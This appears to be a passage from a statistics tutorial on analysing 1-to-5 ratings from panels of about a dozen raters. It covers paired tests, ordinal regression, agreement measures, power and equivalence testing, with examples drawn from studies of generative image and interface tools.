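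The t-test is least reliable when most scores are at the top of the scale. Suppose eight raters give both variants a 5, and the other four give A a 5 and B a 4. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.039. But only four raters have a preference, and they would all agree by chance one time in eight, so the permutation test gives 0.125. If all 12 raters gave A a 5 and B a 4, the differences would have a standard deviation of zero and the confidence interval would have no width, even though another panel would probably not be unanimous.

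Many ties don't necessarily give the t-test too high a false positive rate. If each rater has a two-thirds chance of a tie and is otherwise equally likely to prefer either variant by one point, the rate with 12 raters is 4.7%. Rare, strong dislikes are a bigger problem. Suppose nine people in ten rate A's posters 5 and B's 4.6 on average, while the tenth rates A's 1 and B's also 4.6 on average. Both variants then average 4.6 among all users. A panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody who dislikes A. In that case, the t-test will very likely show A as better, and no calculation on the panel's scores can reveal that the dislike is missing.

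### An example with 15 raters

*LEGOUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that designs user interfaces in stages and lets people correct each stage. Fifteen participants rated interfaces from LegoUI, Claude, Bolt, Lovable and Vercel v0. Each tool produced one interface for each of three prompts. Participants saw the interfaces one at a time, in random order and without the tools' names, and scored each one from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

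LegoUI had the highest average on every criterion. Its lead over Lovable, the lowest-rated tool, was more than a point on all five. Its leads over Claude were smaller and varied by prompt:

| Criterion | Dashboard | Note-taking page | Portfolio | Average lead over Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual coherence | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.06 | 0.64 |

Most of the lead on visual coherence comes from the portfolio page. With 15 raters, the 95% interval for a lead of 0.33 excludes zero only if the standard deviation of the raters' differences is below about 0.6. The standard deviation can be that low when each rater's score is an average over three prompts, but the interval would still extend almost to zero. It also couldn't be used to predict the lead on a fourth prompt.

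Zhou and colleagues compared the tools with paired t-tests and reported effect sizes as well as p-values. Five tools make ten pairs, so comparing them on five criteria takes 50 tests, and the paper describes no correction for multiple comparisons. If there were no real differences, 50 tests at a 0.05 threshold would produce 2.5 false positives on average. LegoUI's large leads over Lovable are unlikely to be false positives, but small leads could be.

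The researchers then chose Bolt for the later parts of the study because it scored highest of the three industry tools. Averaged over the five criteria, Bolt scored 3.38 and Vercel v0 scored 3.35. Bolt was a reasonable choice, since they had to choose one, but a difference of 0.03 points in ratings from 15 people is no evidence that Bolt is better.

### Ordinal regression with raters and prompts

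Ordinal regression deals with both doubts in one model, because it estimates the cut-points and can also treat raters and prompts as samples. It uses all 324 individual scores rather than one number per rater and variant:

$$P(\text{score} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - v - r - b)$$

Here $v$ is the variant's quality, which the team wants to know. $r$ covers the rater's general leniency and personal preference for that variant, and $b$ covers how easy the brief is and how well it suits the variant. Both $r$ and $b$ are **random effects**, so the model estimates how much they vary among raters and briefs in general. The formula fixes the spread of the remaining variation at 1 for every variant, but an extended model can estimate a separate spread for each.

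The result is a difference measured in standard deviations of the hidden judgement. Few readers can picture this, so the team should convert it back into predicted ratings, such as the share of posters from each variant that would score 4 or 5.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data*, measured how much power ordinal models gain over linear ones, which treat the scores as ordinary numbers but can have the same random effects. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of computer-generated text to find realistic cut-points and amounts of variation, then simulated studies of two systems with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and three or ten ratings per text. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings and counted how often each model detected the difference between the systems.

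The ordinal model always had more power. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model did with 100. Its advantage was largest when differences were small and ratings varied a lot, and almost disappeared when ratings varied very little.

There are two reasons not to expect the same gain in practice. First, the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis had the right assumptions by design. Second, Howcroft and Rieser report power but not false-positive rates, and part of the extra power could come from a more lenient test. They adjusted the linear model's p-values for limited data but used the software-supplied p-values for the ordinal model, which normally rely on a large-sample approximation. As a rough guide, using the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.20 in a t-test with 12 raters would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.6%.

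### What goes wrong with 12 raters

With three variants, a full model has 18 parameters. Four are cut-points, two are differences between variants, six describe how raters vary (three variances and three correlations), and six do the same for briefs. There are 324 scores, but the rater parameters have to be estimated from only 12 people and the brief parameters from only nine briefs.

Software often gives warnings, or estimates a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1. Teams commonly respond by simplifying the model until the warnings stop. But if a team removes the terms for raters' personal preferences and keeps only those for their leniency, the model treats a rater's nine comparisons of A and B as independent evidence, which is false replication again.

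A difference can remain uncertain even with many people if they come from only a few groups. *Ordinal Models* gives an example using the moods of 1,160 people at six events, such as festivals. In a model that ignored the events, people who had recently taken hallucinogens reported better moods by 0.39 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.56. When the model allowed the difference to vary between events, the estimate was 0.33, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.84.

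If nobody gives a 1, the team can't estimate the cut-point between 1 and 2 and has to merge the two scores. If every score for A is higher than every score for C, the best-fitting difference between them is infinite.

A Bayesian version of the model combines the data with a **prior**, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the scores. A prior can make infinite differences and perfect correlations very unlikely, so the model gives usable estimates. The interval for the difference between A and B also accounts for uncertainty about how much raters vary, instead of treating that variation as known. The resulting 95% credible interval is easier to interpret than a confidence interval. If the model and the prior are right, it has a 95% chance of containing the true difference.

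But a prior can't replace missing raters. In another analysis of the festival data, *Ordinal Models* estimates a separate effect of hallucinogens for each step on the mood scale. No recent user had chosen either of the two lowest moods, so the estimate for the lowest step came mostly from the prior. Its standard deviation was 1.28, compared with 1.5 for the prior.

For a panel of 12, ordinal regression is best as a second analysis. The team should fit it with two or three reasonable priors for how much raters vary. If the estimated difference between A and B changes noticeably with the prior, there are too few data to support the model. If the model's estimate and the paired difference have opposite signs, the team should first check for unequal spreads or ratings crowded at the top of the scale.

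### Reporting the difference

The report should include the full distribution of scores, because readers can't reconstruct it from a mean and a standard deviation:

| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.50 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2.92 |

Readers can use this table to run the cumulative check or try their own values for the steps. Each entry is a rater's median, which can hide occasional failures, so the team should add a second table with all 324 individual scores.

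Neither table shows which scores came from the same person, so the report also needs the paired difference and its interval. For A and B, it could read: "On these nine briefs, raters scored A an average of 0.83 points higher than B (95% interval 0.13 to 1.54, not corrected for multiple comparisons). Eight of the 12 raters scored A higher, two scored B higher, and two gave both the same score."

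## What does a difference in spread, or disagreement among raters, show?

In the running example, B's scores have a standard deviation of 1.09, compared with 0.65 for A's, so B seems to divide opinion more. A team would want to know whether it does, because if half of users love a variant and half dislike it, the team could offer it as an option, whereas a variant that everyone finds mediocre needs more work.

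The two numbers are weak evidence for this conclusion. Twelve scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and B's lower average leaves its scores more room to vary.

### How precise is a standard deviation from 12 raters?

If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

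Here $s$ is the measured standard deviation and $n$ is the number of raters. The two $\chi^2$ values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 12 raters they are 21.92 and 3.82, so the interval runs from $0.71s$ to $1.70s$. The interval is 0.46 to 1.11 for A and 0.77 to 1.85 for B.

These intervals overlap, but as with averages, the team should test the difference itself. If two separate groups of 12 people had scored the variants, the larger standard deviation would have to be about 1.86 times the smaller one to differ significantly at the 5% level. Here the larger one is 1.67 times the smaller.

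The Pitman-Morgan test allows for the same raters scoring both variants. It takes each rater's total for A and B and the difference between the two scores, then checks whether totals and differences are correlated. This works because

$$\text{Cov}(A+B,\;B-A)=\text{Var}(B)-\text{Var}(A)$$

so the correlation is zero when the two variances are equal. In the running example it is 0.48, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The matching 95% interval for the ratio of the standard deviations runs from 0.88 to 3.2. B's scores could be slightly less spread out than A's among people in general, or three times as spread out.

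All these calculations assume roughly normal scores, which five-point ratings are not. The assumption matters more here than in a t-test, because an average becomes close to normal as the panel grows, while the uncertainty of a standard deviation depends on the tails of the distribution at any panel size. Ratings from 1 to 5 usually have short tails, so the normal formulas probably overstate the uncertainty.

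A permutation test gives a rough check, because it relies on estimated means. It subtracts each variant's mean from its scores, then swaps or keeps each rater's two results in every possible combination. In 308 of the 4,096 combinations, the two sums of squares differ by at least as much as in the real data, so the p-value is 0.075. This is a little lower than the Pitman-Morgan test's p-value, but still not significant.

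### Why a better variant looks more consistent

A variant with an average of 4.9 can't divide opinion much on a scale that ends at 5, because nearly everyone must have given it a 5. For any mean $m$, the standard deviation is largest when every rater gives either a 1 or a 5, and it then equals

$$\sqrt{(m-1)(5-m)}$$

The limit is 2 in the middle of the scale and only 0.62 at a mean of 4.9. (The formula divides the squared distances by the number of raters rather than by one less, which makes little difference here.)

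Research on how people judge the quality of video and other services offers a simple model of this link, called the SOS hypothesis, for "standard deviation of opinion scores". According to the software company Fora Soft, it comes from Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger (2011). It treats the variance of the scores as a constant share of the largest possible variance:

$$s^2 = a\,(m-1)(5-m)$$

The constant $a$ is 0 if all raters give the same score and 1 if they disagree as much as the mean allows. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) uses one value of $a$ to describe the precision of a whole experiment and finds it by fitting the curve to the means and variances of all the rated items.

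| Variant | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest possible | Constant $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| B | 3.50 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 0.32 |
| C | 2.92 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

If B had the same constant as A, its lower mean would give it a standard deviation of 0.85. The difference in means, rather than divided opinion, therefore explains nearly half of the gap between A's standard deviation of 0.65 and B's 1.09. After adjusting for this, B's standard deviation is 1.28 times A's instead of 1.67 times, far below the 1.86 needed for two separate groups.

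The adjustment also changes the comparison between A and C. Their standard deviations are almost equal, but C's mean is near the middle of the scale, where raters have the most room to disagree. The raters therefore agree more closely that C is mediocre than you would think from the raw standard deviations.

The same adjustment helps with published results. In *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images*, Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) turned accident reports into pictures for safety training, as one image or a sequence of four. Experts rated how realistic the pictures looked. Single images averaged 4.14 (standard deviation 1.05), and sequences averaged 3.51 (standard deviation 1.35). The constants are 0.41 for single images and 0.49 for sequences, so the lower average accounts for more than half of the sequences' extra spread.

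The SOS hypothesis describes what typically happens, and a variant that splits people into two camps should lie above the curve. A team can check for this by plotting the variance of each of the 27 posters against its mean. If B's nine posters mostly lie above a curve fitted to all 27, that is better evidence of disagreement than the single comparison of 1.09 with 0.65. The team should not compare the constants in the table with published ones, because each score in the running example is the median of nine ratings, which varies less than a single rating.

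### Taste, scale use or inconsistency?

Even if B's scores really are more spread out, this means that B divides opinion only if the raters like different things. They may instead be using the scale differently, or scoring so inconsistently that their answers would change on another day.

| Check | Taste | Use of the scale | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's ranking of the variants | Differs between raters | Similar for all raters | Differs between raters |
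| Second score for the same poster | Close to the first | Close to the first | Often far from the first |
| Preference on other briefs | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

**Use of the scale** is the easiest explanation to check. If strictness caused most of the spread, scores for different variants would be strongly correlated. In the running example, strictness explains little of the spread, since the correlation is only 0.26 between A and B, 0.07 between A and C, and −0.19 between B and C.

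The raters' rankings, which don't depend on how they use the scale, also differ. Two raters (3 and 6) ranked B alone in first place, while four (5, 8, 9 and 11) ranked it alone in last place. Ten of the 12 ranked A first or joint first, and nobody ranked it alone in last place. The raters seem to place B differently, but a variant in the middle can easily move up or down by chance, so we can't tell from the ranks whether the raters have different tastes or are inconsistent.

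**Inconsistency** shows up in blinded repeats, where raters unknowingly score the same poster twice. If $d$ is the difference between a rater's two scores, half the average of $d^2$ estimates the variance of the random error in one score. Suppose raters score two of B's posters again, which gives 24 pairs of scores. Twelve pairs match, ten differ by one point and two differ by two points. The squared differences add up to 18, so the estimated error variance is 18 / 24 / 2 = 0.375.

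Averaging nine scores divides this variance by nine, to about 0.04. A median is somewhat noisier, but not enough to matter here. The variance of B's 12 scores is 1.18, so random error could explain only a small part of it. Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation when each rater sees only one or two outputs per variant.

Repeat ratings of the same outputs can't show whether a rater's preference extends to a variant's other outputs. A rater who dislikes yellow may give B's yellow yoga poster a 2 both times without disliking B's work in general. To test this, the team can split the briefs into two groups and calculate each rater's average lead for A over B in each group. If the same people prefer B in both groups, the raters differ in which variant they prefer. This check is also rough with 12 raters, since a correlation of 0.6 between their leads in the two groups has a 95% interval from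 0.04 to 0.87.

**The distribution of scores** can show whether the spread comes from many raters or from one. One 1, five 3s, four 4s and two 5s would have the same mean and standard deviation as B's actual scores, but leaving out the rater who gave the 1 would reduce the standard deviation from 1.09 to 0.79. With scores like these, the team should ask that rater what went wrong before concluding that B divides people.

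The abstract of *QoE beyond the MOS* argues that service providers need more than an average score, and proposes measures such as the share of dissatisfied users. In the running example, three of the 12 raters gave B a 2, three gave C a 2, and none gave A less than a 3. B and C therefore have the same share of dissatisfied raters, despite their very different standard deviations. These shares are imprecise. Three out of 12 is compatible with 5% to 57% of users being dissatisfied, and none out of 12 with up to 26%.

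### Spread across briefs

Scores can also vary because a variant handles some briefs better than others. This variation reflects the variant's inconsistency, and it can occur even when the raters all agree that one poster is excellent and the next is poor.

To measure the spread across posters, the team can average the 12 raters' scores for each poster and calculate the standard deviation of a variant's nine averages. In the running example, the result is 0.11 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.15 for C. B's averages vary most because its posters score lower on briefs with many details.

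B's standard deviation is more than five times A's. For two independent sets of nine averages, a ratio of about 2.1 would be enough for a significant difference at the 5% level, again assuming normal data. The running example therefore gives much stronger evidence that B is inconsistent from brief to brief than that people disagree about it. Inconsistency is also easier for a team to act on, because the team can look at the briefs on which B fails.

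A standard deviation calculated from all 108 individual scores for B would mix both kinds of spread. Neece and colleagues' figures for accident pictures also mix them, because they pool several people's ratings of many images.

Neece and colleagues also found a better way to isolate variation in the outputs, which was to generate two results from each prompt and have the same reviewer judge both. The reviewer accepted one result and rejected the other in 22% of pairs of single images and 33% of pairs of sequences. Differences between reviewers can't explain these split judgements, although some reviewers may have been inconsistent. A team can copy the method by generating two posters from the same brief and variant with different seeds.

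### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure that rose when Otani and colleagues used more specific wording, compares two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$, the observed disagreement, is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same item. $D_e$, the disagreement expected by chance, is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. Alpha is negative if scores for the same item differ more on average than scores in the table do in general.

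If we treat each variant in the running example as an item, $D_o$ is 1.37 and $D_e$ is 1.99, so alpha is 1 − 1.37/1.99 = 0.31. This version of alpha treats the steps of the scale as equal. The ordinal version instead uses each score's rank among all 36 scores and gives 0.33.

Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for categories without an order. It treats the difference between a 4 and a 5 the same as the difference between a 1 and a 5, so it tends to be lower for ratings. *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculated kappa and alpha for a set of older image generators. For DALL-E 3, kappa was 0.19 and alpha was 0.34. For Stable Diffusion XL, they were 0.37 and 0.61. Levels of agreement from two studies are comparable only if both use the same measure.

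Alpha also depends on how different the items are. It is 0.54 for A and C alone but 0.15 for A and B alone, even though the raters and A's scores are the same. The drop comes partly from B's wider spread and partly from A and B being closer in quality, which leaves raters with less of a difference to agree on. Variants of one system will often have a low alpha because they are close in quality.

Ku and colleagues found that Text2Live, an image editor that often returned the original picture unchanged, had an average overall score of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost every rating must have been close to 0, so the raters agreed that it failed. Yet its alpha was 0.17, compared with 0.74 for InstructPix2Pix, which averaged 0.27. When nearly all scores are the same, a few different ones are enough to make alpha low.

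### Why a divided panel can give a reliable average

Alpha describes how well individual raters agree with each other. A team that compares variants uses the average of the whole panel, in which many individual differences cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of that average:

$$R_k=\frac{k\,\rho}{1+(k-1)\,\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater's scores and $k$ is the number of raters. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between the items. If alpha is used as a rough value for $\rho$, the average score from 12 raters has a reliability of 0.84 when alpha is 0.31, and still 0.75 when alpha is 0.2.

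The difference between these two quantities affects how to interpret an experiment by Ku and colleagues on the number of raters, in which ten people rated 15 images from the generator Midjourney. The average score stayed near 0.70 on their 0-to-1 scale however many raters they included, while alpha fell from about 0.70 with three raters to 0.64 with ten. They concluded that the score becomes slightly less reliable with more raters, and used three per model in their main study.

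Alpha estimates how well a typical pair of raters agrees, and adding raters does not in itself tend to lower it. If alpha is 0.70 with three raters and 0.64 after seven more join, the first three may have been more alike than the rest. The average from the larger panel is still more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives it a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the average from three raters.

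A more direct check is to split the panel and see whether both halves give the same ranking. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 24 sessions in which people chose the image in each pair with more realistic textures, or declared a tie. The 4,800 comparisons covered eight generators and two sets of real photographs. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups of 12, ranked the image sources separately in each group, and repeated this 2,000 times.

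The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.917. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this into an estimated reliability of 0.957 for the full panel of 24. Because almost every comparison used different images, the result suggests the ranking holds for new images as well as new raters.

This is encouraging for panels of 12, but the conditions were favourable. Each person made 200 comparisons, and the sources ranged from real photographs to generators several years old. Neighbouring generators were still hard to separate. Participants preferred SiT-SDE to SoFlow 27 times and SoFlow to SiT-SDE 18 times, with 38 ties, and many of the generators' confidence intervals overlapped. A ranking can be reliable overall while the order of two similar variants remains uncertain, and teams often want to compare similar variants.

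### When low agreement is a problem

When raters disagree on a matter of taste, their average still estimates the average opinion of people like them. If 60% of people prefer one colour scheme and 40% prefer another, raters who answer honestly will disagree. This disagreement already widens the average's confidence interval. In the running example, alpha is only 0.31, but A's lead over C has a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.99 points. Low agreement does limit what the team can promise any one user, since two of the 12 raters preferred B to A.

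When raters disagree on a criterion they can check, such as whether the date is correct, some of them must be wrong or have understood the question differently. The reviewers of accident pictures agreed fairly well on concrete faults such as watermarks, but much less on whether a scene was realistic. Neece and colleagues concluded that "scene realism" may be too broad and suggested splitting it into more specific criteria.

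Raters can also disagree so much that even their average score contains little information. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students drew a design for a building and then revised it, using either an image generator or a website of existing buildings. Eight judges scored all 72 drawings from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The judges had heard an explanation of each criterion but had not practised on shared examples.

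The researchers measured agreement with an average-measure intraclass correlation, which gives the reliability of the judges' average rather than of one judge. The correlation was 0.157 for the first drawings and 0.208 for the revised ones. By the Spearman-Brown formula, these values imply a reliability of only 0.02 to 0.03 for a single judge, and it would take more than 120 such judges for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

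With so much noise, a real difference between the two groups could easily have gone unnoticed. The revised drawings averaged 2.90 with the image generator and 2.79 with the website, and the difference was not significant. Among students whose first drawings had scored below the median, those who used the image generator scored higher on the revision, and the test for a difference between weaker and stronger students gave a p-value of 0.046. But the unreliable first scores determined who counted as weaker, so some students were probably misclassified. Partly for this reason, the researchers called the result exploratory.

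In a second architecture study, *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven raters scored presentations by seven student teams, four of which had used an image generator and virtual-reality headsets. Agreement was low. Kendall's W, which measures how far raters agree on a ranking, was between 0.234 and 0.466 on the five criteria. With seven raters and seven teams, W has to be about 0.3 to be significant, and it was lower than that on two criteria.

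For each criterion, the researchers then left out the rater whose removal raised W the most, which increased the values to between 0.316 and 0.553. They published both sets of values and treated the comparison between the teams as descriptive only, which was right with so few teams and such mixed ratings.

The increase in agreement is not evidence of better ratings. Removing the rater who disagrees most nearly always raises agreement, even if all the scores are random, and W tends to be higher by chance in a smaller panel. If that rater has a different taste, the team has removed part of what it set out to measure. The team should exclude a rater only for reasons that don't depend on agreement with the others, such as failing a practice check or giving the same poster very different scores when rating it again.

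## What can a dozen raters detect?

Twelve raters can detect a strong shared preference, but they usually miss a moderate one. If 70% of people prefer one variant to another, a study with 12 raters will find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

### Where the number 12 comes from

The number 12 comes from custom rather than calculation. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined all 465 papers from the 2014 CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The 423 papers with participants had sample sizes from one to 916,000, and the most common was 12. Caine warns that a sample size isn't appropriate just because many others have used it. Reviewers make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a study as "too small" without saying what it is too small for. Each extra participant adds some information, and there is no threshold at which a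 sample becomes large enough.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) concludes that there is no standard for how papers on image generators use human raters. An appendix lists how several well-known papers evaluated their images. One had 12 people rank 20 groups of five images, another had 50 people compare 50 pairs each, and others didn't report how many people they used. Cisneros-Velarde used 33 people for each of three image models.

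The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standards for testing picture quality. In its current standard for television pictures, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), ITU asks for at least 15 raters unless the chosen method specifies otherwise. Exploratory studies may use fewer but must be labeled "informal", so a panel of 12 would be informal by this standard.

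Other ITU recommendations specify more raters. Pinson's *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* gives the minimum for internet video and mobile devices as 24. Fora Soft reports that the October 2023 edition of a related recommendation, P.910, specifies 24 raters in controlled conditions and 35 elsewhere. A newer edition, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), has been in force since July 2026, so a team that has to comply needs the number from that edition.

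*Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) summarises results from 60 earlier tests on five-point scales. The smallest gap between two items that a panel could reliably detect was about 0.5 points with 24 raters, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six. For twelve raters, it would be between 0.7 and 1.1. These figures are for single pictures or clips, so a comparison that averages nine posters per variant can detect smaller gaps. Testing many pairs makes small gaps harder to detect. With 100 comparisons, 24 raters can't reliably detect gaps below one point, and detecting half a point takes 80 raters.

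### Power for one pair of variants

Power is easiest to calculate for the sign test. If all 12 raters have a preference, a split of 10 to 2 has a p-value of 0.039 and a split of 9 to 3 has a p-value of 0.146, so at least ten raters must agree for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all possible raters prefer variant A. The chance that at least ten of 12 do so is

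$$\text{power}=\sum_{x=10}^{12}\binom{12}{x}\,\pi^{x}(1-\pi)^{12-x}$$

If $\pi$ is 0.7, the chances of exactly 10, 11 and 12 raters preferring A are 0.168, 0.071 and 0.014, which add up to 0.25.

| Panel | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A | 80% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 raters, one pair | 8% | 25% | 56% | 89% |
| 12 raters, Bonferroni correction for three pairs | 2% | 9% | 27% | 66% |
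| 24 raters, one pair | 10% | 39% | 81% | 99% |
| 48 raters, one pair | 21% | 75% | 99% | over 99% |

To reach the usual target of 80% power with 12 raters, about 87% of people would have to prefer A.

With three pairs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off for each test from 0.05 to 0.017. At least 11 of the 12 raters must then agree, instead of 10, and 80% power requires a true preference of about 93%. With the Holm correction, power lies between the values in the first two rows of the table.

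Ties lower power further. If two of the 12 raters see no difference, at least nine of the other ten must agree for the result to be significant. If each rater with a preference has an 80% chance of favoring the same variant, power for a single pair falls from 56% to 38%.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can recover some of this power because it also uses the sizes of the differences. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, half of them by two points and half by one, and the rest prefer B by one point. With 12 raters, the exact signed-rank test then has 75% power, compared with 56% for the sign test. If all the differences are one point, the two tests are identical. If the few raters who prefer B do so strongly, the signed-rank test can have less power than the sign test.

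Low power matters less if the team has to choose a variant anyway. Lakens points out in *Sample Size Justification* that even a little data then gives better odds of choosing correctly than a coin flip. If 70% of people prefer A, there is an 88% chance that most of the 12 raters will prefer A, a 4% chance that most will prefer B, and an 8% chance of a tie. The panel is therefore much more likely to pick the more popular variant than to prove that it is more popular.

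### Simulating the planned study

The formula for the sign test covers one pair and leaves out the rating scale, ties and the number of prompts. A simulation can include all of these. The team simulates raters with known preferences, runs the planned analysis on their scores, and counts how often the analysis detects the difference.

1. Choose the smallest lead that would change the team's decision. Lakens calls this the smallest effect size of interest. It is a safer basis for planning than the lead the team hopes for.
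2. Give each variant an average quality, such as 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B and C.
3. For each simulated rater, draw a general leniency and a personal preference for each variant. For each brief, draw how easy it is and how well it suits each variant. A standard deviation of half a point for each is a reasonable first guess.
4. Add these numbers together for every poster, along with random noise with a standard deviation of about one point. Cut the results into scores from 1 to 5. Adjust the cut-points until the simulated scores have about as many 5s and ties as real scores from a trial run.
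5. Reduce the scores to one number per rater and variant, then run the planned tests, including the correction for several pairs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new raters and briefs, 10,000 times if possible. The power is the share of runs in which A is significantly better. With 10,000 runs, this share is accurate to about one percentage point.
7. Run everything again with all the variants equally good on average. A significant result should now appear in no more than about 5% of runs.

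The last step shows whether briefs that favour particular variants are causing too many false positives in the analysis by raters.

The team should try several plausible values for the spread of preferences and the noise, because a trial run with three or four people is too small to estimate them precisely. It shouldn't assume the true lead equals the lead in the trial run, since that estimate is even less certain.

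### How many judgements a close comparison needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for studies in which people choose the better of two outputs:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgements needed for 90% power with a cut-off of 0.05, not counting ties. The margin $\delta$ is the share of judgements that favour the better output, minus 0.50. If 60% of judgements favour A, the margin is 0.10 and the team needs 263 judgements. The team needs 66 if the share is 70%, and about 1,050 if it is 55%.

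Small margins are common. Lee analysed Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between generated images. Each comparison was between two models on one prompt and had at least ten judgements. Of 5,016 comparisons, 710 (14.2%) had a margin of 10 points or less. The median margin among those 710 was 4.5 points, which by the formula takes about 1,300 judgements to detect.

The true share of close comparisons is probably higher. With only ten judgements, two equally popular images would show a margin of more than 10 points about a third of the time by chance. The images also came from different models, and variants of one system are likely to be closer.

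Lee's formula assumes that all judgements are independent, so it describes the best case. Lee checked for correlation between judgements of the same prompt in a collection of chatbot comparisons and found almost none, because nearly every prompt appeared only once for a given pair of models. That check doesn't show what happens when the same 12 people judge many prompts.

If judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, 12 raters give the equivalent of at most 60 independent judgements, however many posters they compare. By Lee's formula, 60 judgements can detect a preference of about 71%, or 21 points above an even split. To detect a 60% preference with 20 comparisons per rater, the team would need about 63 raters.

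Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgements. In one of the paper's examples, 56% of 50 judgements favour one model, so the formula gives a required sample of about 730 judgements. But the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the study might need fewer than 70 judgements, or there might be no difference. A pilot of this size can identify a very large difference but can't reliably estimate how many judgements are needed to detect a small one.

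### Typical effect sizes

A team with no data of its own can look at the effects others have found. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to extract statistics from CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023, and found usable effect sizes in 599 of them. They divided the papers' typical effects into thirds by size and used the median of each third as a benchmark for small, medium and large effects.

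The table shows their benchmarks for studies in which the same people tried every condition. It also shows the power of a paired t-test, assuming each benchmark is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Effect at CHI | Standardised effect size | Power with 12 raters | Raters for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.19 | 9% | about 220 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 38% | about 31 |
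| Large | 1.38 | 99% | 7 |

For a single comparison, a panel of 12 has 80% power only if the standardised effect is at least 0.89. Given how much the differences between A and B vary in the running example, that effect corresponds to a lead of about one rating point. A's measured lead is slightly smaller.

These benchmarks are rough. Ortloff and colleagues had to make assumptions to convert several measures of effect size into one another. They also express the medium effect as a 60% chance that a score from one condition beats a score from the other. If that meant 60% of raters preferred one variant, a sign test with 12 raters would detect it only 8% of the time. The benchmarks also cover topics ranging from typing methods to virtual reality. Removing one component from an image generator may have a much smaller effect than switching to a different kind of interface.

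### No significant difference does not mean equal

In the running example, the difference between B and C isn't significant. B's average is 0.58 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.46. The data are compatible with C being slightly better, with no difference, and with B being nearly a point and a half better. A report that called B and C "equally good" would be wrong, because the study didn't settle whether they differ.

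To show that two variants are practically equal, a team needs an **equivalence test**. The team first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, such as half a point in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that B is better than C by half a point or more, and the other to rule out that C is better than B by that much. The variants count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

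For B and C, the 90% interval runs from −0.13 to 1.30, so they fail. They would fail even if their averages were identical, because the interval would still extend 0.71 points on either side of zero. With 12 raters and identical averages, two variants can pass only if the standard deviation of the raters' differences is below 0.96, and for B and C it is 1.38. If B and C really were equally good and the differences varied this much, the team would need more than 60 raters for an 80% chance of passing.

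A wider limit makes the test easier to pass but less useful. With a limit of one point, the team could call two variants equivalent even if one scores 0.8 points higher in the long run. The team must therefore base the limit on what matters to users and set it before seeing the scores.

Counting preferences still gives an imprecise estimate with a dozen raters. If they split six to six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer one variant runs from 21% to 79%.

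### Why significant results from small panels exaggerate

In a study with low power, a difference is significant only when chance makes it look larger than it is. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. A sign test with 12 raters is significant only if at least ten of them, or 83%, prefer A. Every significant result in A's favour therefore overstates the preference. On average, 87% of raters prefer A in these results.

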